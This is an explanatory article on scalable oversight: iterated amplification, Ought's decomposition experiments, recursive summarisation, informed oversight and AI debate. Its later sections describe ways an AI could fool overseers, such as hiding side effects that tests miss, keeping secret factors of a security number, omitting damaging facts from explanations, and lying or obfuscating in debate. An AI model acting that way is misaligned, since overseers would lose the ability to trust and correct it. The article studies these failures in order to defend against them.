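*v* is the network's prediction of the result, and *z* is the actual result, which the rules of the game set at −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. The sum is over the possible moves *a*, where *p*(*a*) is the network's probability for a move and π(*a*) is the probability the search produced. The first part of the formula trains the network to predict who wins, and the second part trains it to copy the search.

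Iterated amplification has a counterpart to the second part but not to the first. As in the transit example, the aim is expressed only in how *H* splits questions and combines answers. The method might therefore work for goals that nobody can write down, but if *H* weighs things badly, there is no final score to correct the mistake.

Christiano had made the comparison with AlphaZero's predecessor in a 2017 essay, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. One commenter objected that every game of Go has a winner, which keeps the program tied to reality, and another added that this is true even when both players make bad moves. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general, and said this partly motivated the 2018 experiments.

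He gave up the outside score because he thought that a search pursuing a simple goal, which works in Go, would not keep a system aligned in the real world. He argued that if an agent already wants to be aligned, letting it think for longer might make it both smarter and more aligned.

### The 2018 experiments

The experiments tested whether *X* could learn at all when its training target depended on *X* itself. Christiano and colleagues chose five puzzles with known answers, hid the answers from the system during training, and used them to check it. A short hand-written program stood in for *H*.

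| Puzzle | What *X* has to answer | How the program splits the question | Times the system consulted the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle? | Find where it is after half the repeats, then do the same again from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Look up the definition, then find the values of the variables in it | 6,000 |
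| Union find | What label belongs to the group of linked points containing this one? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point to another along one-way links? | Find the first stop, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values matching a pattern with blanks add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |

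Suppose the question in the shuffling puzzle is where an item ends up after 12 shuffles. The program queries *X* for the item's position after six shuffles, then for where an item starting from that position would be after six more. If the number of shuffles is odd, the program looks up the extra one itself. Two or three shuffles require no help from *X*, so *X* learns those first. It can then help with four to seven, then with eight to 15, and so on up to 63.

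Mistakes can build up. If *X* is right 98% of the time about six shuffles, a team that needs two such answers will be right about 12 shuffles roughly 96% of the time. Christiano and his co-authors found that the team was slightly less accurate at each level than *X* was one level below, and that *X* was less accurate than the team it was copying.

The shortest-path puzzle is harder to split into simpler parts, because finding the first stop is already most of the problem. The program queries *X* for a first stop, then gets a second suggestion by querying *X* again or picking a neighbouring point at random. It uses *X*'s distance estimates to keep the suggestion that seems closer to the destination. *X* starts by guessing, and its routes improve as it trains on the better suggestions.

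*X* learned all five puzzles, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while the system consulted the program 6,000 to 24,000 times. *X* also trained on a very large number of answers, but the system produced them itself and so needed less outside expertise.

This roughly doubled the computation for each question, because each answer required calling both *X* and *H*′ three to ten times. The researchers generated the answers in parallel on a separate machine, so training took no longer. Both methods had to start with small puzzles and move on to larger ones.

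The paper acknowledges that these tests could not show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model can learn the messy ways in which people would do it. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), it was still an open question in October 2026 which tasks can usefully be split. The puzzles also had answers that a computer could check, while the method is meant for tasks where nobody has a reliable answer to compare with.

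OpenAI described what a person would have to do in the program's place. To defend a computer network, someone would split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways the two might interact. People would also have to handle the smallest pieces, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. OpenAI said using real people would introduce complications and left it for later. Some other methods don't split the task at all. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), for example, relies on experts in different fields who can each say that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

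The experiments also simplified the training data in two ways. First, *X* has to practise on every kind of subquestion that might come up, as well as on the questions people care about, and the researchers could choose puzzles whose questions already included the subquestions. For a transit plan, a designer would have to foresee that *X* needs practice on interest rates, construction delays and commuters' habits. Second, Christiano and his co-authors expected realistic tasks to need many more examples of splitting, because imitating *H* might require a high-quality language model. Such models are now common, so this obstacle is smaller than it was in 2018.

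### Copying the team or earning its approval

In these experiments, *X* learned by imitating the team's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use reward instead, with the team scoring *X*'s answers. *X* would then be like an approval-directed agent with Amplifyᴴ(*X*) as its overseer. Christiano has said he prefers this form of distillation.

Suppose the assistant has to plan a business trip. With imitation, Hugh and his helpers spend an hour on an itinerary, and *X* learns to produce one like it in a second. With reward, *X* tries thousands of itineraries and the team scores a sample of them. *X* may find one better than anything the team would have thought of, or one the team likes only because they missed a serious flaw, such as a connection that nobody could make.

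A commenter on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* considered the imitation version safe and the reward version unsafe, and asked for separate names for the two. He reasoned that if each team consists of one person and two copies of the latest model, and the first model is useless, then the *n*th model imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 people after ten rounds. This is reassuring only if the imitation is accurate and such a group can be trusted. Hubinger later treated imitative amplification and approval-based amplification as separate proposals.

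Imitation may be too weak, however, even when the team being imitated improves every round. Leike and colleagues point out that an expert's crucial insight may barely show in what the expert does, although *H* can reduce this problem by writing down intermediate steps. In 2016 Christiano still thought, intuitively, that a version of HCH built from imitation probably couldn't match the full ability of the underlying learning method, while one built from reward probably could. If he was right, developers would have to choose between imitation, which is easier to trust, and reward, which is more likely to produce a competitive system.

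Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed at DeepMind in 2018, trains each agent with reward. A user first trains a simple agent with ordinary feedback, and that agent helps the user judge a more capable one. For example, a user training an AI novelist would have helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Leike explained in the discussion of Vika's post that people split only the evaluation, so nobody has to know how to divide up the writing. The method therefore depends on judging being easier than doing. If the helpers overlook some aspect of the book, the novelist may do anything with it. Leike later became more optimistic. He wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that a model's criticisms had helped people find 50% more flaws than they found unaided, though on a task that wasn't hard for them. The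 2018 paper leaves open whether one agent's mistakes grow as it helps to train the next.

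## Can hard work be split into pieces that small workers can do?

When applied to real problems instead of the 2018 puzzles, iterated amplification depends on the decomposition assumption. Workers who each see only a small part of a problem must be able to reach an answer together that none of them could reach alone, by steps that each of them understands. This requires more than ordinary teamwork, in which everyone knows what the project is, because a worker may solve one piece of a physics problem without knowing that it has anything to do with physics.

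### Why the workers have to understand the steps

Without the requirement that workers understand their steps, the assumption is a theorem. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study a language model that can pass a question to a fresh copy of itself, which works separately and returns only its answer. They prove that such a model can carry out any computation while each copy reads very little. If the input has length *n* and the computation takes *T* steps, no copy has to read more than about

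*n* + *c* log *T*

symbols at once, where *c* is a constant. One of their proofs imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. A copy may have to say which symbol is at a certain place on the tape at a certain step. That depends only on what was happening one step earlier, so the copy asks other copies about the earlier step, and so on back to the start. For a computation of a billion steps, the place and the step are numbers of about 30 binary digits each. But the chain of copies can be as long as the original computation, and they may repeat each other's work many times unless something stores the answers.

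People can be the parts of such a machine too. Ought, a research nonprofit that tested the decomposition assumption from 2018 to 2020, built a system that records how a person answers questions and reuses the pattern. After an engineer there showed it how to evaluate two short expressions in a simple programming language, it could evaluate every other expression in the language without his help. A large enough group of people could therefore run any program by following rules, whether the program plans bus routes or hacks a bank. But their good judgement, which was the reason for using people, would have no effect on the result.

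### Yudkowsky's test case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that small workers can do much hard work except by running a more intelligent program that none of them understands. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018), he imagines agents that each live for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and are clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asks how a system of these agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks, without running such a program. The one-day limit comes from Christiano's plans, since developers can't collect enough examples of people working for a month.

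Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its error. The Hessian is a table of how the error's slope for each weight changes as any other weight changes. Hessian-free optimisation uses the information in this table to choose better adjustments without writing the table out, which would take a trillion entries for a network with a million weights.

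The method only needs to multiply the table *H* by one direction *v* at a time. It can estimate the result from the slopes *g* at two nearby settings of the weights *w*:

*Hv* ≈ [*g*(*w* + ε*v*) − *g*(*w*)] / ε,

where ε is a small number. An agent that knows algebra could do this subtraction if someone gave it the numbers. But it wouldn't know why anyone wanted the answer, and it certainly wouldn't think of the method.

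Yudkowsky chose this example because he knows of no everyday comparison that can replace the mathematics. People can think of an ordinary second derivative as acceleration, but he doubts that any such metaphor would explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. Even if one existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it. The agents can leave notes for their successors, but each successor has only a day to read them. If an idea takes longer than that to learn and can't be broken up, no agent will ever understand it. Yudkowsky compares the agents' role to that of an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine.

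Christiano replied that he expects even people who each have very little time to eventually reach good enough answers. He described the dispute as "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work" and wanted to settle it by experiment, using simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results. He didn't plan to test Hessian-free optimisation itself, because inventing algorithms was far beyond machine learning in 2018. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good work. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how much time and knowledge each worker needs.

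### A relay of programmers

From September to November 2018, Ought ran an experiment in which players worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both a mathematical idea and a working program. One puzzle is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The puzzles would have taken one of these players 20 to 90 minutes alone, but each player had only ten minutes before passing the notes and code to a new player who hadn't seen any of the earlier work.

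According to Ought, 98 people signed up and took 281 turns on 40 problems, working for about 47 hours in total and solving four. This is only limited evidence against splitting up work, because the average problem got just seven turns, or about 70 minutes, and 15 problems got fewer than five turns. Some of the players also couldn't have solved the problems alone. Ought concluded only that inexperienced relay players are probably less efficient than one person working alone.

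Some players in the relay opened a ten-page document and spent their whole turn reading it. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody found. One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a small job that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. So the relay worked best when somebody had already split the problem well, but the players got little practice at splitting problems.

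Ought also tried splitting questions into trees, as HCH does. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought described the approach as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and thought the groups could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time.

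### Splitting the evaluation instead

In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting the work to splitting its evaluation. It gave several reasons. Dividing any interesting task produced enormous trees of subtasks. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. And if an expert or a trained model can already give good answers, there is no need to rebuild them from small pieces. Recursive reward modelling also splits the evaluation rather than the work.

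In the new experiments, a judge chose between two answers to a question about an album review, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to convince the judge of a wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions. When the experts disagreed about the answer to one of these, a new judge had to decide between them in the same way. One tree of questions grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and had no answer after more than two months. Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

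*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports a simpler test. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert then argued for it using smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The argument passed only if every step did. Ought analysed 49 claims and 2,722 judgements.

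| What the argument contained | Share of passed claims that were true | Share of true claims that passed | Share of all claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

The full arguments helped people who had never seen the review reject most of the false claims. But Ought called the method "brittle" because judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the results depended on how the researchers combined the judges' estimates. The figures in the table use the settings that worked best, which Ought chose after seeing the data. With the median estimate for each step and a pass mark of 75%, the longer arguments gave the right verdict only 55% of the time. Ought couldn't show that they worked better than the shorter ones. Ought's staff also wrote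 both the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited arguments of this length.

If an argument passes only when every step does, longer sound arguments are more likely to be rejected. Suppose judges accept a sound step 90% of the time. A sound argument with four steps, about the average for the longer ones here, passes 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time. One with 20 steps passes only 12% of the time.

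Some evidence also didn't fit into small pieces. In one case the false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which made the claim look likely. Anyone who read the whole review would know that they were immature adults. If *S* is the claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full review, Ought describes such cases as

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6 but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

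The second expert could answer only with short quotations, and the evidence against the claim was scattered through the review. True claims could be hard to support for the same reason, because a paragraph could make it clear that Ebert liked a film without stating it in any one sentence. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases but hadn't yet tested them.

### Summaries of summaries

For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI researchers trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, though it could read only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at a time. A fixed procedure cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, until it had one summary of the whole book. The researchers also showed it the summaries of earlier parts for context.

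People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts. They judged each attempt only against the text the model had been given, which might be a set of summaries, so they didn't have to read the book. Judging summaries of whole books directly would have cost more than 50 times as much for each piece of training data. Splitting the work succeeded here on a real task rather than a puzzle.

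The summaries varied in quality. For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but the model's summaries were on average much worse than those written by people. Many read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the individual steps that produced them, because mistakes accumulated from one level to the next.

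Wu and colleagues wrote that splitting the task "could be fundamentally limiting". In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. A better way of dividing the book might prevent that mistake, but it's harder to see how it would help with a love affair that develops through dozens of small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. A detail in a mystery novel may also seem unimportant until the last few pages.

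People no longer have to divide a novel into pieces for a model to read. GPT-5, released in 2025, could read 272,000 tokens at once, but it became less reliable as texts got longer. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that lets the model choose how to divide a text. The text is stored outside the model, which writes code to search it and can send any part to a helper model. The helper may be able to call helpers of its own. GPT-5 scored as follows with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the helper.

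| Setting | Questions about a codebase | Questions about 1,000 documents | Totals over a long list | Comparisons of pairs in a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reading the text directly | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code but no helpers | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of helpers | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

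GPT-5 scored zero on the thousand documents because they were too long for it to read directly. On the first two tasks, most of the improvement came from searching the text with code, and the helpers added little. The helpers added much more on the lists, because the model had to examine nearly every item and that work is easy to divide.

Extra helpers can also hurt performance. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adding one level of helpers lowered the open model Qwen3-Coder's score on the codebase questions from 66 to 56. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeats the experiments with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. With deeper levels of helpers, these models made redundant calls, which caused long delays and used far more tokens.

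### How small should the pieces be?

Very small pieces work well when somebody already knows the method. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. The researchers gave each move to a separate call of a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, whose prompt contained only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.

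For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and the system requires a lead of *k* votes over a single wrong alternative, it chooses correctly with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.999 and no voting, a run of a million moves would almost certainly contain a mistake. Voting with *k* = 3 raises the chance of getting every move right to about 99.9%, and the real system made no errors.

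The same remedy would not have worked for Ought's disagreeing judges. Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than the wrong one and the voters don't all make the same mistake. The average estimate for most of Ought's steps was above 50%, even when the expert knew the claim was false, so asking more judges would only have made the wrong verdict more certain.

Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separated carrying out a plan from the insight needed to make one. They supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance. Their experiment is strong evidence that many small workers can follow a long procedure, but it has little bearing on Yudkowsky's agents, which would have to invent the procedure.

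For other kinds of work, nobody knows how big each piece should be. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) describes a trade-off between doing too much in one go and stopping too often. When a model does too much in one go, its earlier reasoning interferes with its later reasoning. Stopping often to summarise its progress and start afresh avoids this, but it uses a lot of computation and the model may lose track of a difficult argument.

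We can estimate how well a task will split by looking at how its parts depend on one another. *An approach for systematic decomposition of complex llm tasks* (2025) represents each unknown in a task as a point and links two points if some rule involves both. It then sorts the points into overlapping groups, arranged in a tree, so that every rule fits inside a group. Treewidth measures how large the largest group has to be. If the treewidth is small, workers can solve the groups separately and combine the results, as long as they agree on the unknowns they share.

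Suppose a transit planner has to set the timetable for each bus route. If each route only has to connect with its neighbours, the routes can be split into small groups. But if the whole town must share 18 buses, that rule involves every route and puts them all in one group. The planner can keep the groups small by having each worker in turn update a running total of the buses used so far. However, somebody has to think of using a running total and know what the unknowns and rules are. Finding those unknowns and rules may be most of the work in an open-ended problem.

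### What firms and teams suggest

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people could already answer this question from everyday working life. He accepts that people can split many problems, as they do on assembly lines and in competitive markets with interchangeable products. But a general method for aligning AI has to split every problem it is used on, then every subproblem, and so on down. Wentworth argues that a single subproblem that people can't split without missing something crucial is enough to break the method.

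That is a serious objection if workers can never spend longer than a fixed time on a piece. Developers could give an unsplittable piece to a worker who has a month instead of a day, but they would then need enough examples of month-long work to train a model. They could also split only the evaluation, though Ought's film reviews suggest some judgements don't split easily either.

Wentworth's evidence comes mostly from firms and teams. A business owner knows what a contract is for and a lawyer knows contract law, but Wentworth expects them to write a worse contract together than an owner who also knew the law. An engineer who replied to him had often found that people in teams of ten had to explain things to each other constantly, until they all understood much of the project. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm. The engineer thought such a project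 would collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth as long on it.

Another commenter pointed out that companies accomplish things no individual can, and that the more valuable start-ups tend to have more employees. Wentworth agreed that a hundred people can do more in a month than one, but wanted to know whether they still could if each handled only a small, simple part.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, questioned whether firms are a good comparison. Dai said that economists' theories of why people form firms, instead of all working as independent contractors, assume that people have different interests. If everyone in these models wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiencies would disappear. For example, a manager may hide bad news to protect a budget, but copies of one person working for the same goal would have no such reason to mislead each other.

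Wentworth studied the same theories and drew a different lesson. He thinks a major difficulty is credit assignment, or working out how much each part of an organisation contributed to a success or failure. He argues that this is at least as much a problem of information as of incentives, although economists usually focus on incentives. Even people who share every goal need a way to find out how much their requests burden each other. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who were mostly trying to help, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

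Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates had spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and meeting friends. They agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They trusted each other to report honestly, and the price still saved them a lot of arguing.

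Dai agreed that prices can carry useful information. But he noted that HCH has, in theory, an unlimited supply of free labour, so work that is only detailed and labour-intensive need not be a serious obstacle. He was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, and objected only that Wentworth was too confident in this one. His reply is stronger for the ideal tree than for a real system, whose developers have to pay for every call. Wentworth also worried that persuasive errors would spread up the tree even if everyone in it meant well.

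Wentworth was more receptive to a point from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. A firm has to teach its way of working to every new employee, whereas developers can work out an elaborate procedure once and use it with every copy of a model. Wentworth agreed that this is an advantage, and said that if such a scheme depends on it, testing the scheme on people should be a high priority.

The relay could not settle their disagreement, because both had expected it to go badly. Before anyone played, Shah predicted that with ten-minute turns, one of the harder puzzles would take more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone. He later said he would have been much more optimistic with 30-minute turns.

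## Can the overseer tell good work from work that only looks good?

Even when a job splits neatly, the overseer has to judge the pieces, and a piece can pass every test while doing something nobody asked for. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. An overseer can run it on a thousand scrambled cubes, check that it solves them all and count the moves. But the program might also vary the activity of the computer's memory chips to transmit mobile-phone signals. No test with cubes would reveal that, and an overseer who didn't suspect it wouldn't know what else to test.

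In this example, the overseer wants a program made to solve the cube (X) and do nothing else. It's easy to write a score for X, but much harder to write one for the absence of every possible hidden extra, which Yudkowsky calls Y. He argues that this gives careless developers a head start, because they can train on the score for X immediately while a careful team has to solve a new problem first. He thought such difficulties could easily add two years to a project.

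Christiano argued that the phone signals could appear even though training never rewards them, because an agent rewarded only for X may still come to pursue another aim, Y, and its actions will then serve both. Training doesn't remove the signals if they don't affect how well the program solves cubes.

Yudkowsky was drawn to Christiano's work partly because exact imitation would avoid the problem. A perfect copy of a trustworthy programmer would hide only what the programmer would hide. Real copies are inexact, though. Yudkowsky would still trust a copy that was exactly like Christiano but slightly less clever, but not one that had merely convinced human examiners it was a person, since it could do anything they couldn't detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would work, but he didn't think it was plausible and wasn't relying on it.

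### Knowing what the agent knew

Christiano's answer has two parts. The first is informed oversight, which means judging an action while knowing everything relevant that the agent knew when it chose the action. He wants a smarter overseer, produced by amplification, to have some insight into the agent's thinking, for example from a second model that shares the agent's weights and has learned to explain its actions. The second part is to look for situations in which the agent is especially likely to behave badly, or for proof that it won't. He called both problems hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about them.

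It isn't obvious why the overseer needs the insight as well as the intelligence. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains this with a condition on the ratings. Let *U*(*y*) be the true value of an action *y* to the overseer, and let *B*(*y*) be the rating the overseer gives it. An agent that maximises its ratings will also do its best for the overseer if, given everything the agent knows,

E[*B*(*y*)] = E[*U*(*y*)]

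for every action it could take. In other words, the agent must be unable to predict where the overseer's ratings are too high. An overseer can be smarter than the agent in general and still fail this condition, because the agent knows how it produced this particular action.

Christiano's 2016 essay *The informed oversight problem* turned the difficulty into a formal puzzle, in which an agent can produce a passing answer by taking a shortcut that its judge can't detect. For example, suppose the overseer needs a 600-digit number that nobody can factor, for a security system. The honest method is to generate random numbers and discard those that quick tests show to be unsuitable. The shortcut is to multiply two 300-digit primes and remember them. Both methods give a number that passes the same tests, but an agent that took the shortcut knows the factors and can break the system. A computer can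 multiply the primes instantly but needs enormously longer to recover them from the product, so even a much more capable judge may be fooled.

The overseer could demand a number generated in a provably random way, perhaps from the results of a public lottery. *Informed oversight* mentions this type of remedy but expresses doubt that it extends to very different problems. For example, choosing at random wouldn't produce a good legal contract. The more general remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's thoughts as well as its action, but then the overseer has to understand something about how the agent thinks.

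Access to the same information isn't enough if the overseer can't interpret it. An agent guarding a computer network and the person supervising it may both see every line of the log files. If the agent has learned that a certain sequence of harmless-looking requests comes before a break-in, it can let that sequence through without the supervisor recognizing the threat.

Another option, suggested by Christiano, is to train the agent to choose an action and an explanation together, and to reward it for the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, pointed out that this fails when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose a transit plan works only because it closes the stop outside a hospital. The overseer would rate the plan 9 if it didn't know about the closure and 4 if it did. If a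 full explanation earns 3 points and a vague one earns 1, the agent gets 7 for disclosing the closure and 10 for omitting it. A larger bonus for full explanations would help, but the overseer can't tell that an explanation is incomplete without already knowing what is missing.

An overseer who can't follow the agent's reasons has an unpleasant choice. Christiano describes an AI that recommends a particle accelerator design and supports it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse everything they don't understand. Refusing is safer, but it permanently rules out much of what the AI could do for them.

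### Using AI to find the flaws

Google DeepMind's researchers set a more modest target. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, use the name amplified oversight for methods that aim to judge one output at a time. A person's feedback on that output should be as good as it would be if the person

1. understood all the reasons why the AI system produced it, and
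2. could reflect on the right decision without limit.

Nobody will meet these conditions literally, but a practical method should approximate the judgement they describe, much as iterated amplification approximates the ideal of HCH.

The AI system itself is the obvious place to look for its reasons. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that such a contract does what the client wanted. But a second AI, trained to find flaws, can point a lawyer to a few lines on page 2,140, and the lawyer can quickly decide whether they are a mistake without searching the whole contract.

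The simplest form of help is critique. Checking work is often easier than doing it. The researchers compare this to the distinction in the theory of computation between problems a computer can solve quickly and problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Critiques extend the range of work that people can check. Shah and colleagues report that critiques written by trained models have helped people notice problems in summaries and catch more bugs in code.

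Critiques are useful only if the rater can tell good ones from bad ones. A rater who receives a persuasive explanation may simply defer to the AI, which defeats the purpose of having a rater. Training can also exploit human weaknesses. Reward models, which learn to predict human ratings, tend to favour long answers even when they are no better than short ones. The raters may have preferred informative answers, which happen to be longer, or they may have been tired and used length as a rough guide to quality. Amplified oversight reduces hard questions to easier ones, so it doesn't help with a bias that also affects people's answers to the easier questions. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring such biases and correcting for them if they matter in practice.

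Debate adds a second critic to challenge the first. Two copies of an AI argue in front of a human judge, and each tries to win by exposing flaws in the other's arguments. If the contract's author claims that the client can leave after 90 days, the opponent may cite a clause that seems to prevent this. The author may answer that another clause overrides it, and they then argue about whether it does. They continue until they reach a point the judge can settle by reading a few lines.

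The judge sees only a tiny part of the full case. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones, there are a million claims six levels down, but a debate follows one path through them and the judge settles only the claim at the end. The verdict can still be sound, because a debater who expects the opponent to attack the weakest point has to make every point strong enough to survive. In an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick computations could correctly decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This class is believed to include many problems whose answers nobody could check quickly without help.

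Real debaters aren't perfect, and the method works only if getting away with a lie is harder than refuting one. Shah and colleagues describe several ways this could fail, and experiments on whether debate helps actual judges have had mixed results. The first version of the theory assumed that the honest debater had unlimited computing power. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen and others designed a version in which an honest debater could win efficiently even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

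A dishonest debater can also change its answers to suit the question. In a debate about the contract's notice period, the author might say that clause 14 overrides clause 9, but deny this in a debate about the contract's penalties. Each debate follows only one line of argument, so no judge sees both statements. Beth Barnes and Christiano proposed a form of cross-examination to prevent this. At any point, a debater may question a copy of the opponent that has no memory of the current argument. The copy therefore can't tailor its answer to that argument, and the opponent loses if it contradicts the copy.

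An AI may make a good decision for reasons it cannot explain, such as a statistical pattern learned from millions of cases or a concept for which people have no word. Shah and colleagues want amplified oversight to take account of such reasons, but critique and debate both depend on putting reasons into words.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

In 2020, Barnes described the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into many smaller ones, only one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Cross-examination doesn't help because the dishonest debater can't reveal where the error is.

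The 600-digit number from the earlier example is the product of two secret primes, but the dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The honest debater knows this is false, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The judge doesn't understand those tests but can check a division. So the dishonest debater splits the numbers that might be the smaller factor into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly 99 of these claims are true. The honest debater has to challenge the false one but can only guess which it is, with a 1% chance of being right. If the dishonest debater then splits the chosen range into another 100, the chance of guessing right both times is one in 10,000.

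The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments. If the number really were prime, an honest debater could make the same 100 claims, and all of them would be true. So when nobody can find a flaw in the liar's argument, the judge must either believe the liar or reject sound arguments as well.

Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way round this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims, as before. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each smaller claim is true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then chooses one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

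With the 100 ranges, the estimator can say that each claim is 99% likely to be true. If the judge treats the claims as independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,

so the argument no longer establishes that the number is prime. To rescue it, the prover would have to show that one of the estimates is wrong. But the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so from the prover's point of view 99% is a fair estimate for every range. An argument that confuses both sides therefore gains the prover nothing.

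Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing power as the opponent. In earlier versions that divided claims in this way, a dishonest debater could, with little computation, force an honest one to solve a practically impossible problem.

The main condition is stability, which means roughly that a true claim must have some supporting argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. If an honest prover offers 100 true claims and the estimator gives each of them 99%, the conclusion falls to 37%. The prover can rightly say that every estimate is too low, but an error of one percentage point may be too small to demonstrate. The prover then needs a sturdier argument, with fewer steps or several independent lines of support, and some truths may not have one. According to Brown-Cohen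 and his co-authors, a lack of stability makes the method less useful but not less safe, because the prover may fail to establish something true but still isn't rewarded for lying.

That is a real advance in the theory, but the proof covers only debaters who have both found their best strategies, and training might not get them there. It also requires a judge who is right about the smallest claims, and the judges in Ought's film-review experiment often disagreed about those. Nobody knows how many of the questions people want to give to advanced AI have arguments that are stable in the required sense.

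### Ruling out wrong answers

All of these methods are meant to break the argument into pieces small enough for one person to judge. The experts in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) instead rule out answers to the whole question. A cardiologist may have no idea what is wrong with a patient but be sure it isn't a heart condition. That answer is much less informative than a diagnosis, but it's much easier to get when a question covers several fields and no one is an expert in all of them.

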